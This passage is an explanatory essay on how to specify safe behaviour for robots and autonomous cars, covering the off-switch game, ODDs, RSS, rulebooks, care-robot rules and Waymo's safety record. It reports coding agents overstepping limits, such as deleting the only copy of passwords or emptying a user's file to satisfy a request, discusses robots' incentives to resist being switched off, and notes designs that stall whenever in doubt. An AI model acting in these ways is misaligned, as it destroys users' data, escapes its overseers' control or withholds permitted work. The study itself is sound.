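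Shah and colleagues gave their algorithm the rules of each gridworld and a hand-made list of relevant features. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced these with learned models and reproduced a specific movement skill in a physics simulator from a single state. Working in a hospital is much harder than reproducing one skill in simulation. Some preferences also leave no trace in a room. For example, a quiet ward contains little evidence of how people should behave during a resuscitation.

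### Uncertainty about the objective

The robot could also treat its objective as incomplete evidence of what people want, and let a person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyses when a robot has an incentive to let a person switch it off.

Suppose a robot is 90% sure that an action is good and worth 10, with a 10% chance that it is harmful and worth −20. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If it waits for a person who always permits good actions and blocks harmful ones, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting is better because the robot might be wrong, so a robot that was certain would gain nothing by it.

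People also make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time, waiting is worth only 0.9 × 0.75 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.25 × 20 = 6.25, so the robot estimates that it will do better by going ahead. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves, in a related model, that when the person is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

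A robot's uncertainty about what people value has to include the values its objective might have left out. A robot that is unsure how much people value speed, but has never considered that they might value vases, will not ask about the vase. Its designer can overlook a value in the same way that someone writing a rule can overlook an exception.

### How current agents behave

Recent tests suggest that capable agents still do harm nobody asked for. *IS-Bench* (2025) tested AI models on simulated household tasks. GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% safely. When the researchers stated the safety conditions explicitly, the models planned around them well. They mainly failed to notice hazards that nobody had mentioned, which people expect common sense to catch.

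Most of the 2026 evidence concerns coding agents, which write and run programs on a user's computer. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave these agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder. Some agents deleted the only copy of a set of passwords along with the rubbish. Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped when the request stated what it was allowed to touch, but it overstepped in 17.1% of cases when the researchers removed that statement. *SNARE* (2026), a related study, found unauthorised actions in 19.51% of its tasks.

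*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, November 2026) reported that four strong agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 95% of tasks on average but only 37% without causing a particular harm. In one task, the agent had to merge one file into another so that running the program again would not add the same text twice. It emptied the source file, which met the request but destroyed the user's data. The agent gave up something the request didn't mention to satisfy a stated condition, which is close to what the theorem describes. The household models mostly seem to have overlooked the hazard instead.

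These figures do not measure how often agents do harm in ordinary work, because Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which a weaker model had already done the harm in question, and Qu and colleagues built their scenarios around tempting mistakes. The comparisons within each study are more informative. In Qu and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the software that controlled its permissions. The lowest rates came from a system that asks the user before continuing, which works only while someone is there to answer.

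## The case for explicit rules in a restricted domain

In Qu and colleagues' tests, Claude Code never overstepped when the request stated what it could touch. Many safety engineers would likewise state a robot's limits and keep it out of places where nobody can state them. In the University of York's *Bounding the open context* (2020), Simon Burton of Bosch, one of the engineers who described the semantic gap, recommends a similar approach for cars, in which a company begins with a restricted set of driving situations that it can handle with high confidence and widens the set as it gathers evidence from use.

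Supporters of this approach can agree that nobody could specify a whole city. They restrict the robot's environment until the domain knowledge, which Zave and Jackson call K, is short enough to write down and check.

### Writing an operational design domain

For an automated car, the restricted environment is its operational design domain. *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) gives companies a hierarchy of conditions to describe and a format for describing them.

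Regulators have adopted the idea too. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says they apply to systems that can do all the driving within a defined domain. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft required manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users.

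Suppose a hospital wants a driverless shuttle between its car park and its main entrance. The domain might begin like this, with invented figures:

| Condition | What the engineers write | What the shuttle has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The mapped roads on the hospital site | Its position |
| Speed | No more than 20 mph | Its speed |
| Light | Daylight, above a stated brightness | Brightness |
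| Rain | Less than 2.5 mm an hour | Rainfall |
| Visibility | At least 100 metres | How far it can see |

A human driver would understand "light rain", but the shuttle needs a numerical limit and a sensor to measure the rain. ASAM, a standards body for the car industry, has proposed OpenODD, a format in which every condition is measurable and a computer can interpret the whole description. ISO 34503 doesn't cover the monitoring of conditions, so a company can follow the standard format and still have to work out how the car will detect that it is inside its domain.

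### What the robot does at the edge

Rain can start halfway through a trip. Some automated cars then ask a person in the driving seat to take over. A shuttle with no driver has to stop somewhere reasonably safe, which may take a minute or two of driving in heavy rain. Its designers therefore have to specify how it behaves in conditions slightly outside its domain.

Burton warns that restrictions bring risks of their own. If the domain excludes poor light, the car has to measure the light continuously, and the measurement can fail. Tight limits also make the car hand over to its driver more often, and he considers handovers inherently risky.

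The shuttle's specification would need to limit how often the vehicle may strand patients in the rain. Without such a limit, engineers may be tempted to have it stop whenever it is in doubt, since a stationary robot breaks few rules. Fisher and colleagues point out that an automated air traffic controller could similarly prevent conflicts by grounding every aircraft. They want regulators to state how much traffic such a system must handle, as well as what it must prevent.

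### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Somebody also has to write the rules for driving inside the domain. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is an attempt to do this mathematically, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They start from the legal duty of care, under which anyone whose actions could harm others must take "reasonable care", and interpret it as five common-sense rules:

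- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not take right of way that others have not given.
- Be careful where you cannot see far.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

The requirement, R, in RSS is only that the car never causes a crash. RSS doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't prevent one of them from hitting it.

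The rule about hitting someone from behind needs a minimum following distance. Suppose the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at a rate b_f. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at a rate a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_r. If the cars' speeds at the start are v_f and v_r:

- The rear car travels v_r ρ + ½aρ² while it is responding.
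- It is now moving at v_r + aρ, and needs another (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_r to stop.
- The front car travels v_f² / 2b_f before it stops.

The rear car must have enough room for its own two distances, less the distance the front car covers:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_r − v_f² / 2b_f

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second (about 45 mph), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 m/s² and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The minimum then depends on how hard the rear car is sure to brake.

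| | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance while responding | 10.25 m | 10.25 m |
| Rear car's braking distance | 55.1 m | 36.75 m |
| Less the front car's braking distance | 25 m | 25 m |
| Minimum gap | 40.4 m | 22.0 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that, if their assumptions hold, a car that responds in this way whenever the gap becomes too small will never hit the car in front. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the aim as breaking safety down into conditions that people can check. The argument has the form that Zave and Jackson wanted. S contains the response, and K contains the assumptions about both cars' brakes and the accuracy of the sensors. The car can also work out its response to each nearby vehicle separately and then obey the strictest limit, which avoids some of the trouble with combinations because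 nobody has to list every possible arrangement of traffic.

But changing 4 to 6 nearly halves the gap, and the proof holds for either number. Choosing 6 assumes good tyres and a dry road, and may mean braking more sharply in front of whoever is behind.

The assumption about the front car is also a choice. If that car runs into a stationary lorry and stops dead, the rear car needs 65.4 metres to stop. With a gap of 40.4 metres, the rear car could hit the wreck at about 14 metres a second, or 32 mph. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this kind of risk because a car that treated every vehicle in front as stationary could not drive in normal traffic. They argue that regulators should set the numbers to "reasonable values", which could differ between robots and people and between dry and icy roads. The engineering standard IEEE 2846 covers which assumptions about other road users such models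 should include, but does not set their values.

RSS therefore defines "reasonable care" with numbers that someone must judge to be reasonable. This improves on the Highway Code's "do not cut in" because a certifier can see the numbers, test the brakes against them and ask for different ones after a crash. Whoever chooses the numbers still needs to know how people drive and how much risk they accept.

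### Ranking rules that conflict

Sensible rules can conflict, so engineers must also decide which ones matter more. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method they used on self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule scores every possible outcome by how badly it breaks that rule. For a speed limit, the score could be the time spent above the limit multiplied by the excess speed. A rulebook then ranks the rules. If the ranking is complete, the car compares two outcomes on the top rule first and considers a lower rule only to break a tie.

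Suppose an obstacle appears too close for the car to stop, and the only way round it is across a double line. Avoiding collisions ranks above staying behind the line, so the car crosses. A rulebook can also rank collisions that are the car's own fault as worse than others. Then, if crossing would cause a crash with an oncoming vehicle, the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. This order limits the manufacturer's liability, but who gets hurt affects the car's choice only if a higher rule covers injuries. Censi and colleagues suggest one that scores the energy transferred to human bodies.

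A strict ranking can also produce silly behaviour. If keeping clear of a parked van ranks above staying in lane, the car may cross the line to gain a centimetre of clearance. Censi and colleagues let engineers give two rules equal rank and combine their scores with weights, but somebody has to choose the weights. They say that, ideally, national regulations based on public discussion would set the main priorities and developers would settle the rest.

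Even an agreed order of priorities may not suit every road. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, treats its rankings only as baselines because priorities change with the situation. At a busy junction, for example, hesitation can confuse other drivers. The car has to recognise what kind of situation it is in before it can apply the right ranking, and London and Danks doubted that regulators could specify this ability.

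### Rules with "unless" clauses

Care robots need rules about consent and privacy as well as collisions. Researchers call these SLEEC rules, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Each rule specifies a situation and a response, followed by "unless" clauses that change the response in particular circumstances (*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, 2026). "Unless" is ambiguous in logic, so *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) replaces it with "if, then, else".

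Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, worked out rules for a robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Two of them were roughly as follows:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When someone is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent. In that case, do not call for four minutes.

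Suppose a woman falls at noon and refuses help. One rule forbids the robot from calling anyone until 12:04. At 12:01 the smoke alarm sounds, and another rule requires the robot to call by 12:03. It can't obey both. Because the rules are written in a formal language, software can find this conflict before anyone builds the robot.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. The robot could then always call in time after an alarm, but the woman's refusal would protect her for only a minute even if there was no fire. Giving the smoke alarm priority would avoid that problem, and they say the robot's controls do this while it is running. The software can detect that two rules conflict, but people have to decide how much a refusal should count.

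A second check found a worse mistake. The rule would have forbidden the robot to call for help for an unconscious person, because she can't assent, even though she needs help most. The revised rule applies the ban only if the person is responsive, so the robot needs a way to find out, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for an answer.

The software found this mistake by comparing the rules with a statement of what the robot had to be able to do. It could not have checked them against a purpose that nobody had stated. If the woman has hit her head and insists in slurred speech that she is fine, she is responsive and has refused, so the revised rule still bans the call for a minute. A neighbour would probably call immediately. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell when a set of rules is sufficient. They consider cancelling a robot a good outcome if its developers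 can't agree on its rules or make it follow them.

### A separate layer for breaking the rules

Fisher and colleagues propose dividing an autonomous system's decisions into three layers. In an aircraft, the *reactions* layer does the work of an autopilot, making constant small adjustments. The *rules* layer applies the rules of the air. The *principles* layer corresponds to airmanship and handles unusual situations in which the aircraft may have to break a rule.

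For example, an uncrewed aircraft that is about to crash may have to choose between a populated area and an unpopulated one that it is forbidden to enter. The rules layer would keep it out of the forbidden area. The principles layer should let it cross the boundary and warn air traffic control, because protecting people on the ground matters more than obeying the ban.

This division lets a certifier use different evidence for each layer. Simulations can test the reactions, and formal proofs can show that the aircraft follows the rules in normal operation. If the principles are an explicit list of priorities, the certifier can check the list. Otherwise, the certifier has to stage difficult situations and see what the aircraft does. Fisher and colleagues also want the reasoning to be open to inspection, because inspection could show whether a car was speeding to avoid an accident or had misread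 the speed limit.

The framework puts most of the missing knowledge in the principles layer, where it is hardest to certify. Restricting the domain helps because that layer is needed less often. The layer must still detect abnormal situations, and an aircraft that fails to detect one will keep following its rules correctly.

### How much of the law engineers have formalised

Britain's Naval Authority Group, which certifies shipping for the Ministry of Defence, has used the COLREGs as a source of testable rules. *Maritime Autonomous Ship Systems*, by the engineering company BMT, describes a guide that the company helped to write with the group. The guide sets out what a system must be able to do to comply with the COLREGs. The group drew its certification rules from these requirements and planned to test ships against them in an independent simulation.

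This is a sensible division of labour. Experienced navigators interpret "in ample time" once, experts from the Royal Navy and the coastguard agency review their work, and developers get a definite specification to build to. But BMT supplies the guide on request, so outsiders can't readily compare its interpretations with those of the seafarers in the Kobe survey. A system could also pass the simulated encounters because its developers had prepared for them, unless the authority keeps some of them secret.

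In *NeuroSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) used several language models to automate the translation of Virginia's driving code into temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen and in what order. Earlier researchers had judged 114 of the code's 207 sections relevant to automated driving and had translated six by hand. The models produced usable formulas for 106 of the other 108.

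To check a formula, software generated a short sequence of events that would break it, and reviewers judged whether those events would also break the law. The formulas for 89 sections passed. A correct translation must pass this test, but passing doesn't prove that a translation is correct, as the researchers' own example shows. Virginia requires drivers to pull over for an emergency vehicle "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit", but the formula only requires them to do so "eventually". A car that ignored the siren and pulled over ten minutes later would satisfy it.

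The translation of the ban on aggressive driving was no better. The law describes several kinds, such as speeding and following too closely, but the formula only forbids anything labelled "aggressive driving", so somebody would still have to program what counts as aggressive. Saha and colleagues consider missing vocabulary the main limitation of their translations, which also often left out distances and speeds.

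In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) worked on a narrower problem, translating 20 rules that German courts had derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. One allows a properly stored load to stick out over the line if it would otherwise endanger traffic on the right and doesn't endanger oncoming traffic. Another forbids crossing the line to identify someone who has committed a harmless offence. OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-4.1 translated 15 of the 20 correctly with the best method.

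Newer models would probably do better on the logic. Terms such as "reasonable distance" would be harder for them. GPT-4.1 often turned such terms into labels like "safe distance" with no number, and as Zin and colleagues point out, a model can't determine the number from the wording alone. The translations also handled time badly, partly because the programming language had no built-in way to express it. They did not consistently specify which rule takes priority when two conflict.

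Formal rules can be useful even if the car doesn't use them to drive. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and matched them to driving situations. They used these rules to monitor 20 automated driving systems from research institutions in a national competition, on real roads with simulated traffic. More than half failed to yield properly to emergency vehicles, pedestrians or others with priority, and 85% made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings. Experts confirmed the violations that the monitor reported.

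These figures show that a monitor with explicit rules can catch mistakes in systems that mostly learn to drive from data. The monitor works best for rules whose violation a sensor can observe, such as the ban on crossing a double yellow line. The organisers had designed the situations to provoke violations, so the figures don't show how often such cars break the law in ordinary traffic.

### Who notices that the domain has been left

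The hospital shuttle can detect heavy rain because its designers thought of rain. But suppose a water main bursts on a sunny afternoon and floods the road. The shuttle is still on a mapped road, in daylight, with no rain and good visibility, so every condition in its domain holds, even though its engineers never meant it to drive through a flood.

A human driver would notice that something was wrong without consulting a list. To do the same, the shuttle needs a more general way to detect unfamiliar situations, which requires the common sense that the restricted domain was supposed to make unnecessary. The problem also arises in ordinary service. Jian and colleagues mention a Waymo taxi that reportedly blocked emergency crews.

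The hospital could add "no standing water" to the list, and after a few years on the same roads, it might rarely encounter anything unexpected. It could also put up barriers, ban other vehicles and have staff report burst pipes. These measures use human knowledge to keep K true. They are practical on a private site with one owner but much harder to arrange in a city, where no one controls everything that happens on the road.

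The approach loses most of its advantages in a home. Fisher and colleagues observe that current certification often assumes a finite, unchanging set of hazards that engineers can identify beforehand. They expect domestic robots with care and social duties to need something better. Engineers can define a car's domain mainly by roads, traffic and weather because its task is always driving. A household robot's domain would also have to cover the objects it may handle and the requests it may accept, and the family will keep adding to both.

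Approval for a single chore would suit a robot that only folds laundry. A robot that cooks might have a domain that excludes small children, but a neighbour could visit with a toddler while the robot is draining pasta. The robot has to notice that it has left its domain, and it can't simply freeze while holding a pan of boiling water. A rule to put the pan at the back of the hob would handle this case, but the robot would need another rule for when it is holding a hot iron.

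## The case for using a competent human as the standard

A sensible adult can handle a boiling pan or a hot iron without a rule for either. Some lawmakers and engineers would therefore require a robot to do the job at least as well as such a person, rather than try to list what that person knows. The knowledge can then stay tacit, because a certifier only has to compare the robot's results with the person's. This idea has gone furthest with cars.

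### Careful and competent drivers in law

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes this standard as the existing legal benchmark for human driving. Under British law, driving below it is careless, and driving far below it is dangerous. Courts manage without a detailed definition because most magistrates and jurors have spent years in traffic and can recognise bad driving.

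In Zave and Jackson's terms, the phrase belongs in R, and the engineers still have to find an S that achieves it.

In June 2026 the government published ten draft principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that closed on 9 September. One is that vehicles should take "timely and contextually appropriate action" to avoid harm. Respondents to an earlier request for evidence listed behaviours such as anticipating hazards, but gave no clear definition of careful and competent driving. The government considers this standard higher than average driving, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Some respondents wanted a still higher standard for machines, but the government declined, partly because nobody had defined one. The same objection applies to careful and competent driving.

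It also decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Early British deployments will be too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, and collision figures arrive only after the government must decide whether to authorise the vehicle.

The United Nations regulation on automated driving uses almost the same words, requiring safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers must support their case with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, according to UN News. The regulation is not yet in force. The Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, and it will count as adopted unless enough countries object within six months of the UN's notice (United Nations, 2026). The British government expects it to take effect in early 2027.

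### Driving tests for machines

An examiner doesn't need a value for g_min to judge whether a car has cut in, so one way to apply the standard is to give the car a driving test. According to *Automated vehicles*, DVSA and the Vehicle Certification Agency have adapted the driving examiners' assessment framework to automated vehicles. They intend to use it first for commercial pilot schemes, and the government expects it to help with full authorisation later.

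The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a similar assessment for automated lane-keeping systems. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone who drives well enough to begin training as a driving examiner. This standard is more definite than the British one, because the Dutch testing organisation can identify such people even if it can't state everything they know.

Repeating such a test many times would not make up for the assumptions an examiner can make about a person but not about a car. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake at random, on average once every thousand hours. This is a poor record, since someone who drives an hour a day covers that time in less than three years. The car would still have about a 94% chance (e^(−0.067)) of completing 100 forty-minute tests without such a mistake.

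Examiners can stage difficult situations on a track or in simulation, but somebody has to think of them. The British government reasons that if a vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver when assessed, such vehicles will collectively be as safe as those drivers. That inference is sound for a person, but for a machine it depends on how well the assessed situations represent the ones that weren't assessed.

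### Requirements measured from human vision

A comparison with people can also produce a precise requirement for a single component. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, accept that a full specification of a learned detector may not be feasible. They require, at minimum, that a change to an image shouldn't affect the detector's answer if it doesn't affect what people see. In one demonstration, YOLO v4, a leading detector at the time, mistook a sign in a street scene for a traffic light after they added visual noise too faint for a person to notice.

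For Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, the next step was to measure how much change people tolerate. They scored each change from 0, for no visible loss of quality, to 1, for a complete loss of the visual information. About 2,000 people looked at photographs for a fifth of a second each and said whether they contained a car. Some of the photographs had been altered with effects such as frost or blur. With frost, people's accuracy held up to a score of 0.84, which gives the requirement:

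accuracy on frosted images scoring up to 0.84 ≥ accuracy on the original images

A companion requirement is that frost, up to a score of 0.91, should not change the detector's answers. Software can check both requirements without anyone having to define a car.

None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, though several came close. ResNet-50, a widely used network, misclassified 0.43% of the original photographs and 0.93% of the frosted ones. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, ran a larger comparison with 7,718 participants and 14 kinds of image change. No model matched people across the whole range, although a few did slightly better at particular levels. Models built since then might do better.

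Passing would prove less than the title of the 2022 paper suggests, because the accuracy requirement compares a detector only with itself on clear images. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a network passes because it classifies a third of the images correctly both before and after a change in brightness. An engineer would need a separate requirement for accuracy on clear images. The limits also depend on the photographs. For a set of small, low-resolution pictures, the accuracy limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84.

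The method also works only for changes that engineers can express as a mathematical transformation of the image. In 2020 Hu and colleagues left open how to handle a pedestrian in different clothes or a shadow across part of an object. A detector may also recognise a child as reliably as any person does without warning the car that she is about to run into the road.

### Crash rates against human drivers

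Crash rates avoid this problem because they include the effects of everything a self-driving car does. If the car hits fewer people than human drivers do over the same distance, it may not matter how it recognises a child.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes the largest comparison of this kind. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

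| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The company counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it has to file with the federal regulator. It builds the human benchmark from police records and mileage for the same areas, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so it also raises the human figure for reported injuries to allow for an estimated 32% that go unreported.

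The match is imperfect. For instance, the benchmark can't adjust for the time of day, and unreported crashes may be more common in some cities than others. Such errors would have to be very large to account for an 82% reduction. The company has an interest in the result, but it publishes the data for others to check.

A bigger limitation is that the benchmark includes every driver on those roads, even drunk ones. Suppose, to use invented figures, that impaired and distracted drivers cover 10% of the miles and have half the crashes. Everyone else has the other half on 90% of the miles, which is 56% of the average rate. A car with 30% fewer crashes than average would beat the average driver but have about a quarter more crashes than the sober, attentive ones. Waymo's 82% reduction would meet both standards. A competitor with a smaller reduction might meet only the lower standard, and the British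 law sets the higher one.

Waymo would have trouble calculating the higher benchmark, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and paying attention.

### How many miles are enough

Deaths matter most and are the hardest outcome to measure. In 2013, American roads had about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. If a car is exactly that dangerous, the chance that it drives m miles without a death is

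e^(−λm), where λ = 1.09 / 100,000,000

To have 95% confidence that the car is no worse than this, a certifier needs a distance at which the chance has fallen to 5%. That distance is −ln(0.05) / λ, or about 275 million miles. If people die along the way, the car has to drive further to support the same conclusion:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
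| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Waymo's total is close to the first figure, but the national death rate includes motorways and country roads where its taxis have driven little or not at all. The company says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths meaningfully in its own cities. Serious injuries are more common, so comparing them takes much less driving. At the benchmark rate of 0.21 per million miles, about 14 million miles without a serious injury would be enough.

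Even 14 million miles is a lot of driving for a company that doesn't yet have permission to carry passengers. Scanlon (2021) notes that Waymo's cars had no high-severity collisions in 6.1 million miles of driving in 2019, but that typical human drivers would probably have had few over that distance.

Software updates add a further difficulty. A fleet covering four million miles a week would take 69 weeks to reach 275 million, and its owner would change the software in that time. Waymo combines the miles from all its versions in one total, which is reasonable for measuring the overall benefit of the technology, but a certifier who relies on that total to approve the latest version has to assume that it drives at least as well as its predecessors.

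### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school. The girl got out of a car queuing in the opposite lane and hurried across the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was doing 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The girl had minor injuries.

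Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car braked to under 6 mph before it hit the pedestrian. Waymo's model of a "fully attentive human driver", called NIEON for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", would have hit her at about 14 mph. The modeled driver is sober and already looking in the right direction, unlike many real drivers.

Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that the model begins only when the girl comes into view, while a careful driver would have seen children arriving at school and slowed down before she appeared. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he says that such a driver might even have taken another route, and that older drivers have much better safety records than young ones despite their slower reflexes.

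A rough calculation shows how much the speed before braking matters. Braking at a given rate over a given distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount. That amount was at least 17² − 6² = 253 for the Waymo car and 17² − 14² = 93 for the modelled driver, who starts braking later, assuming he was also doing 17 mph.

| | Speed when the girl appears | Speed on impact |
|---|---|---|
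| Waymo car | 17 mph | under 6 mph |
| Modelled attentive driver | 17 mph | 14 mph |
| Waymo car, if slower | 15 mph | stops in time (225 is less than 253) |
| Modelled attentive driver, if slower | 10 mph | under 3 mph (√(100 − 93) = 2.6) |

The last two rows assume the same braking and the same distance to the girl. They are probably pessimistic, because a slower car covers less ground before it starts to brake. By these figures, a person with ordinary reactions who had chosen to drive at 10 mph would have hit her more gently than the Waymo car did, or missed her.

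A careful driver would not necessarily have been doing 10 mph. The Waymo car was already 8 mph below the limit, and many people would probably have driven faster. But the street had other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles, according to *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution". In March the National Transportation Safety Board had not yet determined the cause.

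Waymo can calculate what its modelled driver would do because the model leaves out how much a careful driver slows down for a crossing guard, for double-parked cars, or for a child on the pavement who might cross. To build a better model, engineers would have to specify each of these responses, but the human standard was supposed to make such a list unnecessary.

Engineers could instead measure caution, as Hu and colleagues measured vision. They might record the speeds of careful drivers outside the school at drop-off time, but they would have to decide which drivers were careful. The British draft principles say that human comparison data should represent drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and obeying the rules. A driver could meet all three conditions and still drive down that street at 25 mph. Alternatively, the engineers could show driving examiners the video, stopping just before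 the girl appeared, and ask how fast they would be going. The answers would give a defensible speed for that street on that morning, but the engineers would have to ask again for a different situation, such as one with an ice-cream van.

### Negligence and shifted risk

Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen argue that a good average safety record is not enough to make a driverless car acceptably safe. They would also ask whether the car drives negligently in particular situations and whether it shifts risk onto vulnerable people.

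The negligence criterion treats the car much as a court treats a person. A doctor who has saved a hundred patients is still liable if she carelessly kills the next one. Koopman argues that the public will likewise compare driverless cars with human drivers one crash at a time. Under this criterion, Waymo has to justify the car's 17 mph in Santa Monica, however many crashes it has prevented elsewhere.

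Risk can shift from one group to another even while the total falls. Suppose crashes by human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, 80 in cars and 20 on foot. With driverless cars, 30 people die in cars and 40 on foot. Total deaths have fallen by 30%, but pedestrian deaths have doubled, and many of those pedestrians never chose to use the new cars. One of the British draft principles is that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", but it doesn't define "disproportionate".

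Waymo's figures show no such shift for pedestrians as a whole. Its cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with the 93 predicted by the benchmark. But the published totals don't count children near schools separately. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported in November that NHTSA had opened a recall query about the cars' behaviour around school buses.

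The main reply to Koopman and Widen is that the number of lives saved depends on average outcomes. Axios puts American road deaths at nearly 40,000 a year. If cars that were only 10% safer did all the driving, they would prevent about 4,000 of those deaths a year, so delaying them by five years would allow about 20,000 deaths. Waymo cites a study in which the RAND Corporation, a research institute, modelled this choice and found that introducing slightly safer cars early prevents more harm than waiting for much safer ones.

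A better record than human drivers have is a strong reason to let a fleet keep operating but a weak reason to leave a known fault alone, since a company can make its cars slow down outside schools without taking them off the road. Judging a fleet by its average record conflicts with imposing extra criteria mainly when meeting those criteria would cause a long delay. It also requires a record, which a company that has just built its first car does not have. Waymo treats its crash figures as a check after deployment and uses other evidence to decide whether a new version is ready.

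Driverless cars can be compared with human drivers because police count road injuries, but most other robots have no record of human performance to be compared with. Hospitals, for example, presumably don't count how often a porter blocks a doorway or upsets a grieving family. A hospital could ask experienced porters to mark mistakes in recordings of its robot at work, but they could judge only the situations recorded.

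## The case for robots that learn common sense

A hospital can show its porters only a limited number of recordings, but a robot could ask a language model whenever it is unsure. Language models have learned from a vast amount of human writing, and many have also learned from images and video. People have written about children who swallow medicine, keeping clear of a resuscitation and how to behave near a grieving family. Supporters of this approach argue that engineers needn't write most of the missing instructions, because the robot can use what people have already written for one another.

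*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, by Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), recalls what roboticists said in 2009 about building Isaac Asimov's fictional laws into a robot: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" A language model, however, can take its rules in English. The paper uses the term "semantic safety" for the many common-sense constraints that nobody could list in full, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove.

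A specification, S, could now include "Do nothing that a sensible porter would consider dangerous". The Highway Code has always relied on sentences like this, but they were useless to machines that could not interpret them. K must then include the assumption that the model interprets the sentence as people would. This moves the problem from S to K, as training a pedestrian detector does, but testers can at least check the assumption by giving the model examples.

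### Where the judgement enters

Suppose a father tells a household robot to put his daughter's teddy bear on the worktop, where the only free space is a hot hob. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's latest system would divide the work. A reasoning model receives the instruction and the camera images, and plans the steps in words. It sends each step as a short instruction to an action model, which uses the instruction and images to produce joint movements. Most robots also have a conventional controller that limits speed and force.

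| Part of the robot | Teddy bear heading for a hot hob | Arm swinging towards a person |
|---|---|---|
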